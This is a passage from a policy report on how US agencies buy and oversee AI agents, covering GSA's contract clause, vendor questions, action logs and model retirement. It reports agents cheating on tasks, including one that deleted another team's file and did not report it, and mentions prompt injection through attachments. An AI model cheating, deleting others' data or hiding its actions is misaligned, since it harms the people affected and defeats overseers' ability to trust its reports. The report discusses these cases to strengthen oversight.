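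None of the three memos requires a buyer to ask which tools an agent can use, what its permissions are or how many steps it can take without approval. The closest requirements are the fail-safe in M-25-21 and the security authorisation in M-25-22. Security staff might well examine the agent's accounts, but they mainly look for unauthorised access, and the benefits agent could send hundreds of wrong letters using access the agency had properly approved.

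In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners published a guide to adopting agents carefully. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) describes it as the first federal guidance specifically on the cybersecurity risks of autonomous agents. A buyer could use it to write questions for vendors, but the federal purchase rules in M-25-22 do not require this.

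### Questions to add before award

A buyer could add the following questions to the solicitation. They are worded for the benefits agent, but most would suit any agent that handles cases.

| Question for the vendor | Reason to ask |
|---|---|
| What can the agent read, change and send, and can we switch off each permission separately? | If the letters tool comes bundled with the case file, the office has to accept a risk it doesn't need. |
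| Which actions does it take before an employee sees the case? | These actions can shape the decision, so they help settle whether the use is high-impact. |
| What does the employee see when approving a letter? | A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary can't notice that it used the wrong person's income. |
| What does it do when records conflict or a search finds nothing? | An agent that guesses may look more efficient in a demonstration than one that stops and asks. |
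| How many whole cases did it get right, and did it get the same results when you ran them again? | Accuracy on single steps can hide errors in whole cases, and the agent may take a different path each time. |
| What happened when you put hidden instructions in an attachment? | Anyone can send the agent a document, including someone who wants to manipulate it. |
| Who made the model, and what have you changed or added? | The contractor may not be able to fix a fault in another company's model. |
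| Can it start or instruct other agents? | A second agent could have permissions that the office never reviewed. |
| What does the action record contain, and can we export it without your help? | The office needs the record for appeals, and some of it may be an official record that the law requires it to keep. |
| How do we stop it, and what happens to unfinished cases? | A letter may already have gone out although the case file still shows no decision. |
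| What can change without our approval? | A test before award covers only the version that the office tested. |
| What would a case cost if the agent needed twice as many steps? | If the price depends on usage, difficult cases could exceed the budget. |

In August 2026, the US National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which explains how agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. Agencies can settle this much more easily before they buy a product than after the vendor has deleted the logs.

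Vendors will usually give good written answers, so the agency should test the important ones. It could build a copy of its systems with invented applicants and keep the letters tool from sending real mail. Some applications should be routine, while others should include two people with the same name, a missing record or hidden instructions. Testers should check the agent's steps as well as its answer, since it can reach the right answer after looking up records it had no reason to see.

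Even if the agent handled 500 different test applications without misdirecting a letter, the agency could only be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of misdirected letters was below 0.6 percent. At 400 applications a day, a rate just under that would still mean more than two misdirected letters a day, or about 600 a year. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 applications without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test applications resemble real ones. For the worst errors, withholding the permission or requiring approval is cheaper and safer than relying on testing.

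Twelve questions and a test are a lot of work for a small purchase. If the agent is read-only and handles no personal data, an agency could ask only about permissions, changes and stopping. The agency should ask all twelve questions if the agent can change records, spend money or contact the public.

### Would more conditions slow adoption?

Officials in the current administration already think the government buys AI too slowly. In a White House (2025) statement on the release of M-25-21 and M-25-22, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Vendors have objected to specific terms in the General Services Administration's draft contract clause, calling its deadlines for reporting changes "unworkable", according to FedScoop. A version of that clause has applied since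 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The concern about paperwork is reasonable. Langevin, who wants stronger oversight, reports that agencies and vendors struggle to reconcile the AI guidance with the ordinary purchasing rules. Large contractors can employ people to answer long questionnaires, so extra questions may push out smaller firms. Delays in buying an agent can also hurt applicants who wait weeks for a benefit that the agent could help process in days.

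Adoption has still grown quickly, with the number of AI uses in the federal inventory rising by at least 69 percent in 2025. This is weak evidence that the minimum practices don't slow adoption, because agencies had until April 2026 to put them in place and most of the uses were not high-impact. But a few questions about permissions seem unlikely to stop agencies from buying agents.

Critics argue that the existing conditions are too weak or that agencies don't follow them. According to Hickok (2026), M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies should update those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so a long contract could run for years without the new terms. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and other civil liberties organisations called the neutrality requirement ill-defined, and some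 commenters on the General Services Administration's clause made the same complaint.

Enforcement may be the bigger problem. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier federal AI policies required. The study predates all five memos, so it is weak evidence of how well agencies follow them, but it suggests that more instructions may achieve little unless somebody checks compliance. Langevin also worries that M-25-21 leaves more to each agency, because small agencies may lack the staff to do what large ones can. One of her examples, the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still writing its procedure for waivers.

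The purchasing rules can also prevent a buyer from getting answers. According to a post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the rules for buying commercial products are badly suited to finding out how a vendor trained its model. The problem may grow, since OMB issued a memo in April 2026 on buying more commercial products and services. Vendors can answer questions about permissions more easily than questions about training, because permissions concern the product's settings and reveal little about how the company built its model.

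An applicant who gets a wrong letter can't rely on M-25-21 in a dispute, because OMB specifies that it creates no rights for the public. The agency has to enforce the requirements against the vendor, and M-26-04 is a useful model. In that memo, OMB tells agencies to make its neutrality requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. M-25-22 has no similar instruction for an agent that exceeds its permissions. The benefits agency should therefore add such a term to its own contract, so that it can stop paying a vendor who won't fix an agent that sends decision letters without approval.

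## Requiring vendors to disclose what an agent is and does

Federal buyers no longer have to write all their own disclosure terms for AI agents. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large shared contracts that other agencies buy through, now has a standard clause, 552.239-7001. The clause mainly protects government data, but it covers agentic systems by name and requires contractors to provide a summary of the steps such a system takes. GSA weakened that requirement considerably between the first draft and the final text, partly for good reasons.

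### Three versions of the clause

GSA circulated early wording of its AI clause in January 2026, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). It published the full draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. GSA then postponed adding the clause to its main catalogue of contracts and gave companies until 3 April to comment, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June, it published a heavily revised draft in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August.

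That round drew more than 75 comments. At the end of September, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which departs from its published purchasing regulation for a class of contracts. Officials could use the clause immediately and have had to use it since 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

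| | March draft | June draft | Notable in the October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Every contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model will process government data, with two exemptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature, including agentic systems |
| Disclosure of the AI used | All AI systems, within 30 days of award | All language models "used or made available" and the firms behind them, by default within 120 days of starting work | Contractor provides documentation where compliance depends on how the model is set up |
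| Intermediate steps | Summary of actions and decision points, choice of model with reasons, and sources | Still a duty to disclose steps | Only what the system performs and records |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for its providers | Four sets of terms, one for each role in the supply chain | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents, and any known breach of the clause | Breaches of the clause only if they are material |
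| Trade secrets | Government keeps confidential documents private | Contractor need not reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets | Wider definition of the contractor's own material |

The March draft was the broadest, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that GSA never defined "AI capabilities". In June GSA limited the clause to language models and exempted those embedded in a "common commercial product" or incidental to the purchase. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade group for small software firms, warns that ChatGPT might be popular enough to escape the clause as a common product, while a specialised health or finance model would still be covered. It also asks what would happen if a vendor added a language model to a product after signing the contract and the model later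 became central to the product.

The October text is better on the first point. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the text covers chatbots, agentic systems, document and productivity tools and similar products if the language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out. The benefits agent clearly qualifies. An email program with a built-in agent probably does too, though it could have fallen outside M-25-22 as an ordinary commercial product.

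Contractors' internal tools are still a gap, as they are in M-25-22. The clause would normally not apply to an agent that a contractor used for its own work on applications, but Will reports that the official in charge of the contract can identify internal tools that the clause should cover. Officials should use that power whenever a contractor's AI handles people's cases, because a wrong refusal harms an applicant just as much when the agent belongs to the contractor.

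### Which model, which documents, which incidents

The most basic thing to disclose about an agent is which model it runs on. The March draft gave the contractor 30 days from the award to name every AI system it used for the contract. The June default was 120 days from the start of work, according to *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government. If the benefits agent started on the first day, it would handle about 34,000 applications before the contractor had to name the model. Officials could set an earlier date in the contract, and for an agent the sensible date is before it handles any real cases.

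The Coalition objected to the phrase "or made available". Read literally, the phrase would require a large company to list every AI tool its employees could open, including tools unrelated to the contract. The complaint is fair, and such a list would not help the benefits office much. A list of the agent's tools and permissions would be very useful to the office, but GSA did not ask for one in March.

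An official could still have tried to get this information, because both drafts required the contractor to hand over certain documents on request. These included documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", which could cover permissions, and anything else the agency needed for the impact assessment under M-25-21. But the drafts covered only "existing commercial documentation". A contractor could send its standard product manual, which would describe every tool the product supports but not how this particular office had set it up.

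The October text partly fixes this by requiring the contractor to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. But this requirement still concerns compliance with the clause, which is mostly about data. An office that wants a full list of permissions should request it separately, in the format of its own register entry.

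The office should also get permission to publish the contractor's answers. Under the March draft, the government could not disclose a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. The June draft added that contractors did not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. These protections are reasonable for a company's code, but if the contractor marks its whole reply as confidential, the office may learn what the agent can do and be unable to tell residents. The simplest solution is to list in the contract the facts that will go in the public register, such as the model's name, the permissions and the actions that need approval.

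The 72-hour notice probably wouldn't cover many of an agent's wrong decisions, because both drafts borrowed the definition of "incident" from federal information security law. That definition would probably include the benefits agent sending one resident's income details to another, since this exposes personal data, but not the agent refusing 50 people because it misread their payslips, since this involves no break-in or leak. The Coalition complained that the June draft did not define incidents specific to AI, and the complaint applies even more to agents. The Coalition wanted a definition partly to spare its members duplicate reports, but the public would benefit too.

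The June draft also required notice within 72 hours of any known breach of the clause. The final text limits this to material violations. That seems right, because a contracting officer who gets a notice about every late form may overlook an important one. But an agent could send a letter without approval and still comply with a clause about data. The benefits office should define its own reportable events: any letter sent without required approval, any use of a tool outside the agreed permissions, and any error that affects more than a handful of applicants.

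### The duty to summarise an agent's steps

GSA dealt with agents most directly in a paragraph of the March draft on human oversight. If a system used "intermediary processing such as reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes", it had to summarise the steps between the data that went in and the result that came out. Officials had to be able to see the summary in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on screen. At a minimum it had to contain:

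- the actions the system took along the way, and its decision points
- the system's choice of model for each task, with the rationale
- the method it used to retrieve data, with full sources, direct links and relevant excerpts

The second item, model routing, means sending easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one, which many products can do. The choice of model can matter to an applicant. If the benefits agent sent a blurry payslip to the cheap model, which misread it, an investigator would want to know that the payslip never went to the better model.

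Asking for the rationale was a mistake, or at least a risk. A language model can nearly always produce a reason, but the reason is further generated text and may not describe what led to the choice. Suppose the benefits agent sent the blurry payslip to the cheap model. An investigator who asked why might get the answer that the image was clear, even though the agent had never checked it. If she believed that answer, she would be worse off than if she had no explanation and looked at the payslip herself.

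GSA's final wording is more careful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes it for private companies that might copy it. Paragraph (f) requires a summary of recorded intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and human reviewers' access. GSA specifies that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The contractor must provide the summary through a documented API, an interface that lets other software request the data, and include an administrative audit trail.

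The API is an improvement over a summary on a screen. The benefits agent would produce 400 summaries a day. A person who spent two minutes on each would need more than 13 hours, so nobody would read them all. Through the API, the office's software could search every summary for a warning sign, such as an income search with two matches, and send only those cases to an employee.

But the duty extends only to functions that the system performs and records, so a vendor whose product records little has little to summarise. This is a serious limit, because most of the products in the AI Agent Index had no detailed action traces. A contractor whose agent logs only the final letter could argue that it had complied in full. The clause may even discourage logging, because vendors must disclose every function they start to record.

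GSA also allows for products that can't yet produce the required summary when the agency awards the contract. The contractor must then use its best efforts to develop the function and provide an interim alternative. This is a sensible way to avoid excluding a good product over a missing feature, but it is much less suitable for an agent that is already sending letters to residents. The benefits office could set a deadline for adding the function and keep the letters tool switched off until it is available.

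Both drafts made the government the owner of logs, and of any "action produced by" the system, by counting them as government data. The final definition of government data excludes "technical system-level generated information", and a contractor might argue that this exclusion covers a list of tool calls. That argument looks weak for an entry showing whose income record the agent opened, because the entry contains information about a resident. Still, the office would find it easier to name the action record as government data in the contract than to argue about it during an appeal.

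GSA's privacy rules could also make the log less useful. The June draft required contractors to have audit systems that tracked data processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". This had a good aim, to stop a contractor's engineers from reading residents' files, but a log that records only "opened one income record" can't help anyone discover that it was the wrong record. The office needs one version without personal data for the contractor's engineers and a complete version that only the office and its auditors can open.

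### A sample summary

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an applicant shares her name with another resident and the benefits agent uses the other woman's income by mistake. The table shows roughly the summary a contractor might provide under the final wording. The last column is not part of the summary.

| Time | Summary of recorded steps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Read the application form and two attachments. | Which details it relied on |
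| 9:02 | Sent the attachments to a smaller model for reading. | Why it chose the smaller model, and whether that model had trouble reading them |
| 9:03 | Searched the population register by name and date of birth. One match. | Nothing important |
| 9:04 | Searched the income data by name. Two matches. Opened the first record. | Why it opened the first, and that it never used the date of birth to tell them apart |
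| 9:05 | Wrote a case note: earnings above the limit. | That the earnings might belong to someone else |
| 9:05 | Drafted a refusal and held it for approval. | Whether the other income record would have changed the result |
| 10:41 | A caseworker opened the draft and approved it two minutes later. | Whether she looked at the income record |

The line at 9:04 is enough for an employee handling the appeal to find the mistake. She would see two matches, open the second record and discover that the agent had used the wrong one. She would not need to know why the agent picked the first. The March version would not have supplied that reason either, because it required a rationale only for the choice of model. But it did require relevant excerpts from the sources, and an excerpt showing a different address or employer from the application could have alerted the caseworker before she approved the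 refusal.

The summary is less helpful for spotting steps the agent missed. It shows a search by name, but a reader has to know that the agent should also have used the date of birth. The office could list the steps it expects for each type of application and have a program compare the summaries with that list. This will not work for every case, because the agent chooses different steps when the records conflict. But a few rules should hold in nearly all cases, such as always confirming the date of birth before opening an income record.

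The amount of detail the summary leaves out also matters. The agent made about 25 tool calls on this application, and the summary has seven lines. If the contractor's software had shortened the line at 9:04 to "Checked income data", the summary would still have been accurate, but it would have hidden the mistake. The contract should therefore require the summary to include the number of matches for every search and an identifier for every record the agent opened. It should also give the office access to the full action record.

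Zava suggests pulling one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing. One is better than none, but the office should deliberately choose harder applications, such as those with a shared name, a missing document or an error from the income database. These will show much more about what the product records, because almost any product will produce a tidy summary of an easy application.

### Can a reseller disclose what its supplier won't?

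The benefits office's contractor did not make the model inside its product, which is normal. According to the Coalition's comments, most contractors either configure someone else's language model or use it as it is. The large model providers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and don't sign separate compliance statements for each customer's contract. The Coalition says contractors therefore cannot compel providers to give "the level of intermediate-step disclosure the proposed clause requires".

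The contractors had good reason to worry about this. In March GSA made the contractor responsible for its providers' adherence to the clause and gave the clause precedence over any conflicting commercial terms. But that precedence affects only what the contractor owes the government. The provider has not signed the contract and can keep refusing, which could put the contractor in breach of the clause with no power to prevent it.

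The June draft tried to spread responsibility across four roles in the supply chain: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The contractor had to either impose each role's flow-down terms on the firms in that role or obtain a signed statement from each firm that it had met the requirements. Letson and colleagues call the second option a practical alternative but warn that it relies heavily on what third parties choose to state.

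Industry was not satisfied, and the Coalition considered both routes unrealistic. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the changes but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that the contractor exists, much less want to sign its terms. ACT asked GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that do not host a service. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Palantir, which sells data software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

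There are good arguments for keeping the duty anyway. The contractor chose the model, and the office has no contract with the company that made it. If the contractor can answer every difficult question by referring the office to its supplier, the office has no one it can require to answer. The government is also a very large customer. A model provider can easily ignore one reseller that wants special terms, but it has more reason to change its standard terms if every reseller to the federal government needs the same ones.

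More importantly, contractors can see much more of what an agent does than the objection suggests. In a typical agent, the model requests a search of the income database, and the contractor's software runs the search and sends back the result. The contractor can record the request and the result without the model provider's help. The Coalition itself accepts that a contractor can document its instructions to the model, its checks on data retrieval and its sampling of outputs.

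The provider holds some information that the contractor can't get, including how it trained the model and how the model processes a request internally. It may also hold records of any step that runs on its own computers, such as a built-in web search. The objection is convincing for this information but weak for the lookups, notes and letters that matter most to an applicant. Both drafts combined the two kinds in one long list of obligations, which made the whole list easier to attack.

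The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accept them, from which contractors could choose. This would help both sides, because GSA has far more bargaining power than a small reseller, and one negotiation with each provider would replace hundreds of failed ones. A city could not do this alone, but it could copy the federal list.

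GSA did not adopt that idea in the clause. It dropped the four roles and tied the duties to the data, which is close to what the chip company Nvidia had asked for. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," Nvidia's external affairs chief wrote, according to Will. The terms now flow down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI and handle government data. The contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors. It can show compliance through flow-downs, signed statements and records of its own checks.

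This works fairly well for the benefits agent. The model provider receives residents' applications, so it handles government data and the terms should apply to it. If the contractor ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would never receive the data and would have no obligations to the office. The contractor alone would have to answer for the agent. It could not explain how the developer had trained the model, but it would have every record of what the agent did.

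Under a further GSA exception, contractors need not pass on the requirements about foreign control to developers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as the model. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish only the model's parameters.

The settlement on liability favours the contractors. If the provider refuses to reveal which steps ran on its computers and the contractor can prove that it asked, the contractor may well have used its best efforts, even though the office still does not have the information. The office can avoid this only by asking before it awards the contract, while it can still choose a competitor whose provider gives better answers.

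Civil liberties groups focused more on another part of the clause, GSA's requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". Several of them, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had objected to it, and GSA removed most of that language. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center called the result "a significant improvement" and said it also protects government data better. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation remained uneasy because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and she did not know what that meant. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought some terms could still keep technology companies out of the market.

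Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed at a hearing in July that GSA protect records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does. GSA put a similar definition in the final text. This change may prove useful for agents, whose logs are a good example of such records. One search of the income data reveals very little, but a year of searches could show someone planning a false application which applicants the benefits office checks most closely and what makes it suspicious.

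The same definition could give officials an excuse for secrecy. They might refuse to release even a count of an agent's errors, arguing that the count would reveal how the office works. GSA wrote the definition to limit what contractors do with the government's information, so officials should not use it to decide what the government tells the public.

### The European clauses and the GovAI FactSheet

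A network of public buyers and specialists, supported by the European Commission, published an updated set of EU model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025. The clauses are based partly on terms that Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases of algorithms, and buyers can choose whether to use them. There is a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The benefits agent would need the full version, because the EU's AI Act treats AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk.

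The full version overlaps with GSA's clause, including on technical documentation and automatic logs. It is better for the applicant in one respect, because the supplier must help the public body explain an individual decision and the main factors behind it to the person affected. GSA's summary goes to officials, and an applicant would see it only if the officials chose to share it.

An explanation of the main factors would not have been enough in the case of the shared name. It would have correctly stated that the agent drafted a refusal because the income was above the limit, but not that the income belonged to someone else. The applicant might realise that the amount was wrong if the letter stated it. Otherwise she would need the line from the summary that shows two matches. A city could reasonably combine the explanation duty from one template with the record of steps from the other.

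The European clauses are attached to a main contract and leave matters such as payment and liability to it. A city that added the clauses without changing the main contract could have a detailed list of duties but no clear penalty for ignoring them.

The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet is much simpler. The Coalition, a group of mostly local US governments, grew out of an initiative by the city of San José in 2023. Its FactSheet is a form on which vendors describe a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, performance, bias and the conditions in which it works badly. A small city can attach the form to a request for bids without hiring a specialist lawyer, which is a considerable advantage over GSA's clause and the European ones.

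The form was designed with predictive and generative models in mind, and it shows. A vendor could describe the benefits agent's input as "applications" and its output as "draft decisions", and both answers would be correct. A reader would not learn that the agent looks up incomes, writes in the case file and sends requests for documents without approval. A city that buys agents should add at least four questions to the form:

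- What can the agent read, change and send?
- Which actions does it take without approval?
- Which steps does it record, and in how much detail?
- Which steps run on another company's computers?

Vendors may leave such questions blank. Few companies commented on their entries in the AI Agent Index, but they had little to gain from answering researchers. A vendor that wants a city's business has more reason to answer. The city can refuse to consider a bid with an incomplete form, which is easy when several vendors are competing but harder when only one product meets its needs.

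A completed FactSheet can also contain false or vague answers, and on its own it only describes the agent. The city should make it part of the contract. If the vendor wrote that the agent cannot send a refusal without approval, and the agent sends one without approval, the office can then treat the wrong answer as a breach and withhold payment.

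## Testing an agent again when its model or tools change

A vendor's answers on a form like the FactSheet can be right when the city signs the contract and wrong six months later, and test results can go out of date too. In the sample register entry, caseworkers tested the benefits agent in May, but nobody had repeated the test after a new model version arrived in September. GSA's clause has terms for this situation, but they mostly cover model changes, and an agent's behaviour can change for other reasons.

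### What can change after approval

The benefits agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and memory. The model provider can retire the model, which forces the contractor to switch to another. The contractor can edit the instructions, perhaps so that the agent asks for fewer documents. The office can connect a new tool, such as one for closing cases. An agent instructed to keep waiting times short might then close applications whose documents are late, which it could not do in the original tests. Memory can change the agent's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. An agent that keeps notes between cases might record that a certain employer's payslips are always correct, and stop checking them.

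Changing an agent's instructions can greatly change its behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but four models cheated more. The tasks involved hacking, so these rates don't carry over to casework. Still, a contractor can't assume without testing that stricter instructions make an agent safer.

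A new model can also force the contractor to change other parts of the agent. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's newer models no longer let developers adjust "temperature", a setting that controls how much the output varies between runs. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model through its instructions instead. A contractor who had turned the temperature down to get consistent drafts would have to change the model and the instructions at the same time.

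| Change | Do the clause's terms cover it? | What the office could add |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | Yes, with notice and a trial of the successor | A guaranteed trial before the switch |
| The product sends more work to a cheaper model it already uses | Unclear, because the contractor hasn't discontinued or replaced a model | A record of which model handled each step |
| The contractor edits the instructions | Only if the edit makes the agent materially worse and the contractor notices | A version number for the instructions and a test before each edit takes effect |
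| The office adds a tool | No | An internal rule that nobody connects a tool before testing it |
| Memory builds up | Probably not, unless the contractor notices a problem | A limit on what the agent may keep, and tests on a copy with its real memory |

### What the contractor owes the office

If the benefits office has the clause in its contract, the contractor must make reasonable efforts, before discontinuing or replacing a model, to let the office use the successor alongside the current model, with the successor's documentation. Zava puts the minimum trial at 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and warns that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

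GSA used the same periods in its March draft, which did not define "major" or "minor". Developers choose their own version numbers, so they could label a model that behaves very differently as a minor version. The office should ask for 30 days every time and have the contract name the exact version. If the action record includes the model's full name, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, an auditor can see which day the version changed.

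The contractor has lighter duties when another company controls the model's retirement, as with the benefits agent. It must pass on the provider's notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

The contractor must also report any material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate or truthful. It must describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and the harm found. The rule can cover edits to instructions, but the deadline is seven days after the contractor identifies the change. If the contractor edits the instructions on 1 October and discovers on 20 October that the agent has stopped checking dates of birth, it has until 27 October to tell the office. By then the agent will have handled about 7,200 applications.

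A contractor that never tests its edits may have nothing to report because it hasn't identified any harm. The office should therefore require a test of each edit and advance notice of the important ones. GSA's March draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a service provider or materially changed an existing one, and a city could copy that term.

GovWin warned that small businesses might struggle to keep up with notices of changes when the AI platform they use changes often. A running list of changes that the office can check at any time would be easier for a small contractor than a letter about each one. But a change of model or permissions should still wait for the office's approval.

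### The right to test and suspend

The government may run its own automated tests on the system "as deployed and configured" for its users, in the words of the March draft. This matters for an agent because a contractor could get excellent answers from the new model by itself without showing what it does with the office's instructions, tools and records. Will reports that the final text lets the government test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". That wording is broad enough to cover whether the agent opened the right income record.

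In March, GSA required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for testing the live system, but it now requires only best efforts to do so. Zava suggests trying this way of testing during the pilot. That is good advice, because an office that first tries it during a forced migration may find that it doesn't work.

The government can also suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which a contractor might have read as requiring proof of a problem. An office can now act on a suspicion. But if caseworkers then have to handle applications by hand, at 40 minutes each, eight of them can finish 96 a day, and the other 304 applications pile up. The office will be much more willing to suspend a new model if it can go back to the old one, which is possible only until the provider retires it.

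### A timetable from a real retirement

Anthropic retired one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November 2026. According to its own page, it notified developers on 30 September, 61 days earlier. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. These dates would have applied to the benefits agent if it had run on this model and the clause had already been in the contract.

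| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 30 September | Anthropic notifies the contractor |
| Wednesday 7 October | Last day for the contractor to tell the office |
| Saturday 31 October | Last day to begin a 30-day trial |
| Sunday 29 November | Last full day of the old model |
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic retires the model, and requests to it fail |

The office would have had 24 days between hearing the news and the last day it could start a trial. Waiting until then would be a mistake because the results would arrive just as the old model was withdrawn. A trial from 14 October to 12 November would leave 17 days to fix problems, choose a different model or arrange for caseworkers to take over.

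Claude Opus 4.5 is the next model to retire. On 23 November, Anthropic gave notice that it will retire the model on 22 January 2027. An office running an agent on that model has to begin a 30-day trial by 23 December, and much of the trial will fall during the holidays.

These dates apply when the contractor gets the model from a platform that Anthropic operates. Other platforms can set their own. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic retired it. That was 32 days' notice, so a 30-day trial would have had to begin by 2 August. A contractor could have waited until 7 August to tell the office and still met its deadline, but by then it would have been too late for a full trial.

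The benefits agent would not run on Copilot, but other sellers also set their own dates for retiring models. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Sonnet 5 on the German IT company's service, while Anthropic won't retire the model before 30 June 2027. A seller's date can be later than Anthropic's. Heroku, a cloud platform, kept Claude Sonnet 4 until October 2026, although Anthropic had retired it in June.

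Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its Claude API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. A contractor that buys through a cloud platform might argue that it never received a notice and that its five business days never began. The office can avoid this argument by counting the days from when the provider or platform publishes the retirement date.

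### How much a change of model can matter

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The benefits agent could do something similar by marking an unanswered application as withdrawn, which would shorten the queue but make the applicant lose her benefit.

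Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table includes further results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
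| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences between models from the same company are the most relevant to a buyer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so an office that approved "a Google model" would know very little about how often it cheats. But an office that refused every new version to avoid risk might keep a model that cheats more than its replacement.

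The office also cannot rely on the platform's suggested replacement. When GitHub dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro, it suggested Gemini 3.6 Flash. T-Systems suggested replacing the same model with Gemini 4 Argon. If two contractors on these platforms each followed the advice, they would end up with different models, and tests of one contractor's agent would not show how the other's behaves.

Gray Swan set out to catch agents taking shortcuts, but many applications to the benefits office offer none worth taking, so a rate of 62.8 percent doesn't mean that an agent would cheat on 251 of the day's 400 applications. The contractor's instructions could also raise or lower the rate. Still, the headline quotation in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes a reasonable case for taking even minor cheating seriously. InternetUA mentions a supporting Anthropic study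 from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

The simplest way to test the new model is to repeat the test used on the old one. In May the caseworkers found 12 errors in 500 drafts. If they found 20 errors in 500 drafts from the new model, they could not conclude much, because the difference could easily be due to chance. To detect a rise from 2.4 to 4 percent reliably, they would need about 1,900 drafts from each model.

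The office can learn more from the trial by giving both models the same applications. The old model keeps working normally, while the new one drafts letters that nobody sends and notes that don't enter the case file. Caseworkers read only the cases where the two models disagree. A 30-day trial covers about 21 working days and 8,400 applications. If the models reached different results on 5 percent of them, caseworkers would have 420 cases to read, which would take 70 hours at ten minutes each.

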